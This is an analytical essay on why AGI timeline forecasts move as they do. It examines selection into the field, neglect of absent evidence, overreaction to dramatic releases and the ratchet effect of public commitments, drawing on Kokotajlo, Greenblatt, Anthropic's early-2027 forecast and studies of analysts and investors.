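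As on Metaculus, a whole field's opinion can move one-sidedly even when its members' opinions don't, because new arrivals amplify the response to breakthroughs and departures hide some of the response to disappointments. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 members think AGI is less than ten years away. If a breakthrough persuades another 100 outsiders of this and 30 of them join, the share with short timelines rises to 69%, although no existing member has changed their mind. If a disappointment instead changes the minds of 20 of the original 60, the share falls to 40%, but it falls only to 44% if half of those 20 leave for other work.

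For individuals, by contrast, selection predicts that timelines should move later on average as people learn more. If initial guesses scatter on both sides of the best estimate, people who join because they expect AGI soon will tend to have guessed too early. Correcting those guesses may have contributed to the revisions of 2025, but it can't explain why so many of these people moved their timelines earlier between 2020 and early 2025.

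When Eli Lifland discounted short timelines in 2021, he was trying to correct for his impression, which he had not measured, that people in the field were "selected for short timelines". The drawback was that this gave him a general reason to distrust people whose views he later came close to sharing.

He partly attributes his mid-2024 revision to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. This is social influence, another rival explanation to motivated reasoning. He might have wanted to agree with them, which would be a motive of a kind, or he might have learned from their arguments. In both cases, the direction of his revision depended on the people around him, not on when he wanted AGI to arrive. Social influence can also move forecasts later, as it did Kokotajlo's in February 2025.

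### What the revisions rule out

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all moved their timelines later in 2025. This rules out the crude version of motivated reasoning, in which people known for short timelines are too attached to them to heed disappointments. The two camps also didn't move apart, as we would expect if the wish to be right drove their updates. In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who had expected slower progress, moved his timelines earlier. Prominent sceptics did the same in 2026, along with almost everyone else.

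Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by about the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, then later raised it to 26%. These changes allow a rough check on the size of any bias. If the good news of early 2026 was exactly as strong as the earlier bad news, an even-handed forecaster would have returned to 25%. One who gave good news 15% more weight than bad news, like the students in the IQ experiment, would have gone to about 27%. One as biased as the participants in the experiment on misfortunes would have gone to about 41%.

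If the two surprises were about equal, his revisions are hard to reconcile with the largest bias in the experiments, but they are consistent with both the smaller bias and no bias. A 15% bias would also be undetectable in Kokotajlo's record, because rounding a date to the nearest year can change a revision by more than 15%.

Revising a timeline later doesn't prove that a forecaster is free of motivated reasoning, either. Someone who dreads AGI might have given too much weight to the disappointments of 2025 because they suggested a few more years of safety. In that case, revisions that seem to rule out a bias toward early AGI would be evidence of a bias toward late AGI. Forecasters could make this easier to test by recording, before an important benchmark score or report comes out, which result they hope for.

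## Are breakthroughs easier to notice than disappointments?

Forecasters with no preference about when AGI arrives could still revise their timelines more readily after breakthroughs than after disappointments, because breakthroughs are easier to notice. A new capability arrives on a particular day, usually with a demonstration. When an expected capability fails to arrive, no particular day or event draws attention to its absence, so forecasters may overlook it.

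Suppose Nadia gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and is waiting for an AI that can run a small business unaided. She thinks this AI has a 3% chance of appearing each month if AGI is coming by then, and a 1% chance if it isn't. If it appears next month, she should raise her probability of AGI by then to 75%. A month without it should lower her probability to 49.5%, a change she would hardly notice, but two years without it should lower it to 38%.

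If she stays at 50% for those two years because nothing has happened, and the AI then appears, she will go to 75% when she should be at about 65%. She responds to the breakthrough by the right amount, but she ends up too high because she didn't lower her estimate during the wait.

### How people treat things that don't happen

The feature-positive effect is the tendency to give more weight to what is present than to what is absent. *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) tested it on 126 students using two decks of cards with letters on them. The students saw a table of how often each letter was present or absent in each deck. They then learned which letters a card had and which it lacked, and said which deck it more probably came from, or whether both were equally likely.

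The letters on the card always favoured one deck and the missing letters favoured the other. When the letters on the card pointed to the right deck, students chose it 60–68% of the time across versions of the experiment. When the missing letters pointed to it, students chose it only 24–33% of the time, no better than guessing among the three answers. The bias persisted even when the table gave only the frequencies of missing letters.

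A forecaster has to think of the missing capability herself, so she might do worse than these students, who knew which letters were missing. But expertise may help. In the only earlier direct test that Cherubini and colleagues could find, doctors making real diagnoses showed no significant neglect of absent symptoms, although they may have been relying on other symptoms that were present. Paying more attention to events is also often sensible, because events are usually rarer than non-events and so carry more information, as Omar's breakthrough did.

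Stock-market investors also underreact to the absence of news. Giglio and Shue (2013), in *No News is News*, studied more than 5,000 company mergers between 1970 and 2010. A merger's weekly chance of completion rose from zero just after the announcement to a peak around week 25, then fell back to zero after a year. Share prices moved as if this chance varied about 25% less than it did. Changes in risk and trading costs couldn't explain the pattern.

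In the second half of that year, investors were in much the same position as a forecaster waiting for an overdue capability. Each quiet week was bad news, but they remained too hopeful. Early on, they had underestimated how quickly the chance of completion was rising, so ignoring the passage of time doesn't always make people too optimistic. The mispricing was worst where trading was expensive, which kept better-informed investors from correcting it, and most AGI forecasts have no traders to correct them.

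### Being surprised by what you expected

Joe Carlsmith had followed AI closely and expected language models to improve fast, but some part of him was still surprised when he first tried one of the new models of early 2023. In his essay on predictable updating, he describes this as a gap between his explicit beliefs and his gut.

Carlsmith's clearest example is about the simulation hypothesis rather than AGI dates. In April 2023, a paper described 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at the picture in the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something like this, and a friend had told him so.

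Probability theory limits how much an expected event can justify. If H is early AGI and E is the release of an impressive model, then:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A forecaster who was 90% sure that the model would be this good can therefore multiply her probability of early AGI by at most 1/0.9. If that probability was 40%, it can rise to about 44%. A jump to 60% would mean she had made an error somewhere, unless the model also did things she hadn't expected.

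The error may instead be in the original forecast. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly clever. She puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages 18%. When the model comes out and is as clever as she expected, the risk feels like 50% to her. If that reaction is reasonable, she should have said 42% from the start, but if 20% was right, she is overreacting to a vivid experience.

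Carlsmith generally trusts the later reaction, because his future self will have seen more. He makes an exception for known biases, such as that of a nervous flyer who thinks a crash is much more likely once aboard. He has also noticed people reacting too little when AI passes a milestone that once sounded alarming. Everyday life feels the same as before, so they conclude that it can't have been the milestone they had in mind.

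### Dramatic evidence and plentiful evidence

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people pay too much attention to how extreme evidence is (its strength) and too little to how much of it there is (its weight). An earlier manuscript, enclosed with Tversky's research report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), describes one of their experiments. They told 16 Stanford students that a coin, when spun, landed on one side 60% of the time, but didn't say which side. The students then saw results from various numbers of spins and estimated the chance that the coin favoured heads.

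| Result | Correct answer | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

The correct answers are the same because heads lead tails by five in both cases. Across the twelve results the students saw, strength influenced their answers nearly six times as much as weight, when the two should have counted equally. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that a forecaster might overreact to a spectacular demonstration, which is like five heads in five spins, and underreact to a year of slightly slow results on dozens of tests, which is like the 33 spins.

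To explain a related pattern, Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can usually tell whether news should raise or lower their estimate, but not by how much. People therefore treat most news as moderately important, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In one experiment, 500 people guessed which of two decks a card had come from, and treated the weakest clues as about twice as informative as they were. In another, 500 basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning during a game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the last.

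Option prices on the American stock market followed the same pattern. Months before an option expired, traders' implied beliefs about the final share prices kept moving back and forth, although the daily news contained very little information about those prices. If AGI is years away, most model releases, like first-quarter baskets, provide little information about the outcome, so forecasters will probably tend to overreact to them.

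This theory applies only to evidence that people notice, and its creators say that people may ignore very weak information. So forecasters would push their dates back too far after an uneventful quarter only if something made them think about it. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) build their own model around salience, which determines what people attend to. The model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, and both conditions hold for AI progress.

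How people react to news also depends on what they are asked to estimate. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying situation but overreacted when revising a forecast. A forecaster might therefore take too long to accept that AI progress has slowed, yet move her AGI date too far after one bad release.

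Together these findings suggest that forecasters will overreact to dramatic releases and underreact to slow changes, whether the news is good or bad. Under motivated reasoning, the size of their response would instead depend on which news they want. Salience would bias forecasters towards early AGI only to the extent that breakthroughs are more dramatic than disappointments. They probably are, since companies hold launch events for their successes and seldom announce a failed training run.

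But good news can arrive gradually too. In 2025 many forecasters gave less weight to AI companies' steadily growing revenue than to METR's disappointing study of programmers. They may have done so because the study was easier to notice, whereas a general preference for good news would have had the opposite effect.

### Two disappointments in 2025

The disappointment over GPT-5 had a clear date, because anyone could try the model in the week OpenAI released it and see that it was not a large advance. At least two forecasters responded quickly. Kokotajlo moved his median later by a year and a half that same month, and within two weeks of the release Greenblatt lowered his probability of early automation. A commenter on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research thought the release had lengthened many people's timelines.

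It is harder to tell whether they overreacted. Wiblin (2026) recalls that in the second half of 2025 people's forecasts moved to later dates than they had given before the first reasoning models. Overreaction first to o3 and then to GPT-5 would explain this swing, but some of the movement only reflected the passage of time. The Metaculus median also shifted to later dates too soon for GPT-5 to be the main cause, so Metaculus users must have been responding mostly to less conspicuous news. This is evidence against the salience argument, at least for a large group.

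Greenblatt's revision was also less of a reaction to GPT-5 than its timing suggests, since most of his argument was about the whole year. His earlier expectations were not proved wrong on any single day, but the release gave him an occasion to check them.

The weaker returns from pretraining became apparent gradually, with no release date to mark them. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's forecasts quotes a remark from February 2025 in which he mentioned the slowdown only in brackets, as an influence on his intuitions. He didn't say how much the slowdown contributed to that month's one-year revision.

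The slowdown seems to have affected him without ever prompting a revision of its own, which is roughly what the salience argument predicts. But he did notice it, and so did others. The LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which looks ahead to the models of 2025 and 2026, mentions a "recent flurry of articles" suggesting that AI had hit a wall. GPT-4.5, a conspicuous example of the slowdown, also came out in February.

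A small response may also have been correct. Pretraining doesn't need to keep improving forever if it has already produced models that other kinds of training can build on, so a forecaster who expected trial-and-error training to take over had little reason to move their timeline much later. The two disappointments differed in importance as well as visibility, so we can't say how much visibility contributed to the difference in response.

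### Giving disappointments a date

If forecasters miss shortfalls because no event draws attention to them, regular measurement should help. METR estimates the time horizons of new models, and a model below the trend is as easy to see on its chart as a model above it. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days and to reach two weeks, at 50% reliability, around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, his forecast implied a time horizon of about ten hours in August 2026. A best score of five hours that month would have been a measurable disappointment, as easy to notice as a score of 20 hours.

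Rassin (2014) found experimentally, in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, that people neglected absences less after he told them that the answer might lie in something missing. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) reports that people notice missing information when their expectations are explicit and something prompts them to compare those expectations with what they see. A forecaster needs both, so she could write down what she expects AI to do by next June and set a calendar reminder to check what hasn't happened. *What Indicators Should We Watch* makes expectations explicit by listing signs that would distinguish a slow path to AGI from a fast one.

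The AI Futures Project adopted a version of the second step in 2026, when it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Scheduled updates make forecasters consider quiet quarters they might otherwise ignore. We can't yet tell whether these updates make forecasters more willing to push their timelines later, because the group's median forecasts for automated coding have moved earlier at every update so far.

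Forecasters who follow a schedule can also hold extra reviews. The group published its November 2026 revision five days after METR's report, and called it the "Q3.5" update because it fell between the regular ones. Forecasters are unlikely to add a review when nothing has happened. Frequent reviews also expose forecasters to more weak evidence, which they may overreact to.

Relying on one metric is risky even if everyone checks it regularly. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted how heavily forecasters relied on METR's time horizons, which were the best data available but only one data set. Another complained that METR's tasks covered narrow algorithmic work and not software engineering as a whole. Greenblatt warned that the existing tasks might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours. If the measurements stop working at that length, forecasters could mistake the limits of the test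 for a slowdown in AI.

Forecasters who follow a single metric can also miss both advances and disappointments. One reader pointed out that GPT-5 was notably better than its rivals at hacking, which someone watching only time horizons could have missed. In the same year, AI's poor performance on messy everyday jobs barely showed up in tests made of tidy, easily checked tasks. Those tests would have kept a forecaster well informed about the kinds of progress they measured, but wouldn't have helped them notice weaknesses elsewhere.

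## Do public commitments hold forecasts in place?

Forecasters who notice a disappointment and weigh it fairly may still be reluctant to publish a later date. According to the ratchet claim, once someone has publicly given a short timeline, moving it later hurts their reputation more than moving it earlier, so the published date only moves earlier. Unlike an earlier date, a later one can look like a failed prediction and weakens the case for any urgent action the forecaster has called for.

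### How a ratchet differs from stubbornness

Ordinary stubbornness wouldn't have this effect, because it slows revisions in both directions. Suppose Priya starts a year with a published median AGI date of the end of 2030 and reviews it every quarter. The good and bad news cancel out, so her private median ends the year where it began. If she is stubborn, she publishes a new date only when it differs from her last published one by at least two years. With a ratchet, she publishes any earlier date at once, but a later date only when it is at least three years after the last one she published.

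| | Private median (end of) | Published if stubborn | Published if ratcheted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| First quarter | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Second quarter | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Third quarter | 2031 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Fourth quarter | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 |

The ratcheted Priya's published forecast stays at the earliest date she believed during the year until enough bad news pushes her private median three years past it. So if a forecaster is ratcheted, we should see many small moves towards earlier dates and a few large, overdue moves towards later ones.

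Public commitments can also discourage people from moving their forecasts earlier. Someone known for saying that AGI is decades away may find it more embarrassing to move their forecast earlier than to move it later. Public commitments would bias the whole field towards early dates only if people with short timelines had made more of them or faced worse consequences for breaking them.

### What commitment does to other experts

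The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over about two decades and found that those whose predictions had failed often defended them as merely early or almost right. He also asked experts beforehand how much each outcome would change their minds. Those who turned out to be right updated roughly as much as they had said they would, while those who turned out to be wrong updated much less. "Merely early" is an especially safe defence for an AGI forecast, because nobody can refute it as long as AGI hasn't arrived.

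People seem to resist news only when it counts against their own decisions. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (Beshears and Milkman, 2011) describes a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw in which participants put more money into a failing project if they had started it themselves than if someone else had. When the project was doing well, it made no difference who had started it.

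Beshears and Milkman looked for the same behaviour in stock analysts' forecasts from 1990 to 2008. In their example, most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share in the first quarter, but Analyst A expects $1.10. The company earns $0.90. Analyst A then cuts her total forecast for the other three quarters by only one cent, while Analyst B, who had agreed with the majority, cuts his by six. Analysts like A became less accurate as a result, so they probably weren't relying on better information.

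*When They Are Wrong, Analysts May Dig in Their Heels*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that analysts held to their forecasts whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. This suggests that commitment impedes revision in both directions. Analysts do also show a one-way bias. Beshears and Milkman cite a 1999 study in which analysts overreacted to good news and underreacted to bad, but that study examined responses to news in general, not commitment.

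Concern for their reputations doesn't explain the analysts' behaviour very well either. Beshears and Milkman looked at an annual survey in which clients name the best analysts. Its results are a good predictor of pay. Analysts who stuck to extreme forecasts after being wrong tended to do worse in the survey, even after allowing for their accuracy. They may have been protecting their self-image and hurting their reputations in the process.

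Economists have also modelled forecasters who do care mainly about how they look. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, imagined a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to seem a fast learner. At first the manager makes bolder changes than new information justifies. Later the manager becomes unwilling to change course at all, since a change would suggest that the earlier decisions were mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo's record fits the first stage of this pattern but not the second. He moved his forecast by forty years between 2018 and 2020, but his revision of November 2026 was probably a bigger change of mind, measured in odds.

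The evidence on professional economic forecasters is divided. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested whether forecasters imitate able colleagues to seem able themselves. For example, if able forecasters seldom need large revisions, others would keep their own revisions small. The data didn't fit this explanation, because the forecasters' biases made them look more like people with large errors. But Deschamps and Ioannidis (2013), in *Can rational stubbornness explain forecast biases?*, found signs that forecasters were managing their image in GDP forecasts for the G7 countries from 1989 to 2010. They underreacted more when a large revision was a strong sign of low ability.

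AGI forecasters might worry more than economists do about looking inconsistent, because nobody can score their forecasts yet and an audience has little to judge them by except how often they change their minds. That worry would discourage large revisions in either direction. For it to make forecasters revise earlier more readily than later, their audience would have to punish moves to later dates more than moves to earlier ones.

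### A year in the title

*AI 2027* had such an audience, partly because of its title. The title named the year Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought most likely, although their medians were later, and they couldn't revise it when their forecasts changed. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote online that his timeline had already extended past 2027 when the scenario came out, and was now a bit longer. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the exchange, along with a remark by Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, that "timelines keep expanding".

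News outlets covered the change in January, after the group released its new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a leading "doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

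Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding had moved by only about two years. In its correction, the AI Futures Project said that newspapers had exaggerated the retreat in several ways besides comparing a most likely year with a median. Some had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Others had attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but they came from Eli Lifland's more conservative settings. TechCentral.ie's dates seem to have come from those settings too. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

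The ratchet claim depends on this kind of penalty. The forecasters could have avoided the headlines by keeping their old dates, and they had to spend time explaining that they had backed down less than people thought.

But they had been publishing later dates for most of a year by then. Kokotajlo moved his median later in several small steps, whereas a ratcheted forecaster would have stayed silent for longer and then made one large jump. The group's switch to roughly quarterly revisions should also make later dates easier to publish, because readers come to expect changes and each revision stands out less.

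In the subtitle of its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. But the evidence since the January headlines hasn't justified a substantially later date, so we don't know whether the headlines made the group more reluctant to publish one.

Forecasters can also be embarrassed by moving their dates earlier. In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date earlier, and the article reporting this was headlined "I was seriously wrong". That month, a Chinese news site wrote in its headline about Kokotajlo's revision that he had changed his tune. These are only two headlines, but they suggest that journalists find a forecaster's change of mind interesting in either direction.

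### Anthropic's date

AI companies have more at stake than independent forecasters, because their leaders' forecasts help to attract investors and employees and to influence governments. Most leaders have avoided saying anything that could clearly turn out to be false. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google DeepMind considered AGI "plausible" by 2030, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Neither statement would be proved false if AGI took another fifteen years.

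Anthropic went further and told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, though he thought the company deserved some credit for making a forecast at all.

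He first had to work out how strong the forecast was. In a blog post, Anthropic said that it expected powerful AI by then. In its formal submission, it said only that such systems could emerge that soon, though it also said they would be built before the presidential term ended in January 2029. Both documents cited an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a still weaker forecast, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Amodei's other statements varied too. Lockwood quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, according to Forethought, he called those years possible and 2030 almost certain.

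Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%. If so, a missed date shouldn't damage its credibility very much. Greenblatt put the chance that powerful AI would not arrive by early 2027 at 94%, so a miss would be less than twice as likely on his view as on Anthropic's. Its arrival by then would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on his. The public would probably judge a missed date more harshly, particularly if people remembered only the strongest wording.

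He also wrote down a possible route to powerful AI in March 2027, so that people could check the forecast before its deadline. He compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length.

| | Speed-up of the company's research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half of human work |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
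| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all of the work | All or nearly all |

Greenblatt expected the end of 2026 to look roughly like the March row. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its new model made staff about four times as productive, which would have put it ahead of the June row, while Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 times fell short of the March row. The two measures aren't identical, but he had warned that people would find it hard to settle how much AI was speeding up engineers. While that remains unsettled, a company that wants to keep its forecast date can cite the higher estimate, even if critics cite the lower one.

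The deadline for Anthropic's forecast hasn't passed. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. He would wait until July to call the forecast clearly false, if AI still obviously couldn't automate AI research or most remote work by then. His 6% estimate predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

The company has already had one occasion to revise its forecast, though. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened, although he thought the situation was complicated, and he found no public sign that Amodei had moved his AGI date later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's essay noticed that the early-2027 claim had become more definite over time and then disappeared from Anthropic's posts for a while. The only recent mention the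 commenter knew of was by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, in September.

In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away, and asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he urged policymakers and industry to treat this as possibly the most serious threat to national security in a century. A later date would have made that appeal less urgent. Anthropic's record therefore fits a ratchet better than Kokotajlo's does, but Amodei may simply have believed his date throughout, and the events of 2026 gave him some reason to.

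For public commitments to act as a ratchet, people would also have to believe in later dates than they give in public. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers it respected still expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and were "doubling down" in private as well as in public. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to have been hiding later dates to protect their reputations.

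### Dates that slide

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that company leaders keep moving their dates later without admitting it. In August 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In April 2025 Fortune reported that he expected AI to surpass humans at almost everything in two to three years. Critics compare this to Elon Musk's habit of saying that fully self-driving cars are about a year away.

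The comparison is partly unfair, because AI that talks like an educated person is a much easier milestone than AI that surpasses people at almost everything. By January 2026 Amodei's range had also shrunk to one to two years, so his dates hadn't moved later since the previous April.

A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year can be correct to repeat the same number of years, but not indefinitely. If the median is always two years away, the chance of five years passing without AGI is only 18%, so someone who still says "two years" after those five years should suspect that the yearly chance was too high. This is easy to overlook when forecasters state the time remaining instead of a date.

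Forecasters can also keep a date by saying that the expected advance hasn't really been tried yet. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Greenblatt replied to people who still expected reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, to produce a jump in progress. They argued that AI companies had been using poor practice tasks, known as environments, and that the jump would come once models trained on good ones.

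Greenblatt thought better environments would matter, but that the existing trend already included such improvements. Each advance looks big enough to break the trend from inside a company, but he thought the trend consisted of such advances and would slow down without them. He counted perhaps two breaks in the trend in about twenty years, one when deep learning first worked at a large scale and possibly another when companies began scaling up pretraining. He was also unimpressed by the argument that companies had been mismanaging their largest training runs, because even if they were wasting three-quarters of their computing power, fixing that would add only about half a year of progress.

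The argument about environments resembles the "merely early" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts. If forecasters can always say that a disappointing scale-up wasn't the real one, no result can lengthen their timelines. Greenblatt still thought forecasters should give each striking advance some chance of beating the trend, though he admitted that he had given this one too much at the start of 2025. Coding agents did then improve faster than he expected, so the optimists may have been partly right, whether or not better environments were the cause.

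Greenblatt also committed publicly to a way of revising his forecast, rather than to a date. In his essay on Anthropic, he wrote that he would probably move his timeline slightly later if 2026 went as he expected, and further if progress was clearly slower. If AI was instead speeding up research engineers threefold by June, his median for fully automated AI research would move to about mid-2029. A forecaster who has said in advance when he would move later loses little by doing so, and might lose more by not doing so.

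### Sceptics who went on record

Public commitments to long timelines haven't held very firmly either. In 2022, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. Later that year, he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he seemed to have unintentionally become known as "a long AI timelines guy", and that he had since moved his forecast substantially earlier.

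Ege Erdil changed his forecast less. In 2025, according to Forethought, his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If the milestone he dated to 2040 in November 2026 is about the same, his forecast moved only five years earlier, much less than the title of his 2025 podcast episode suggests. He had reasons to doubt that the year's evidence meant AGI was near, so the small change isn't necessarily stubbornness.

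Late in 2025, according to Transformer, Gary Marcus and the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton were among other sceptics who committed themselves to the view that scaling was finished and AGI wasn't coming soon. In early 2026 Marcus estimated that AGI was about ten years away, far sooner than he used to estimate. But he could have reached that estimate before the new coding agents appeared, so it doesn't show how he responded to them. Patel is a clearer case because he had publicly defended his doubts for a year and a half before he shortened his timeline in November 2026.

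A paper's title can also tie sceptics to a position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* less than two weeks after *AI 2027*, and people began citing it as proof that AI was useless. The two had to explain that "normal" didn't mean trivial. They later wrote that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, and that things would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. These were clarifications more than revisions, but they would make it easier for Narayanan and Kapoor to adopt earlier timelines without appearing to concede.

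A sceptic's reputation may also depend more on a label, such as "long timelines", than on a date. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed that the meanings of these labels had changed (Toner (2025), in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*). Before ChatGPT, she writes, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, while people with "long" ones saw no sign of it in the next thirty. She recalls a 2016 essay that used 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, company leaders and traditional sceptics mostly gave dates between three and twenty years away.

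Someone who expected AGI in 2060 and now expects it in 2040 can still be a sceptic, with the same allies and opponents, which makes it easier for sceptics to move their forecasts earlier. Moving later is harder for people with short timelines, because "short" now means only a few years and a five-year delay can put them in the other camp. This shift in labels could make forecasters slightly more willing to move their dates earlier than to move them later, even if journalists and readers treated every revision alike.

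A commenter on Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Unlike Erdil or Marcus, most of them had presumably never published a date, so a public commitment can't explain their long timelines.
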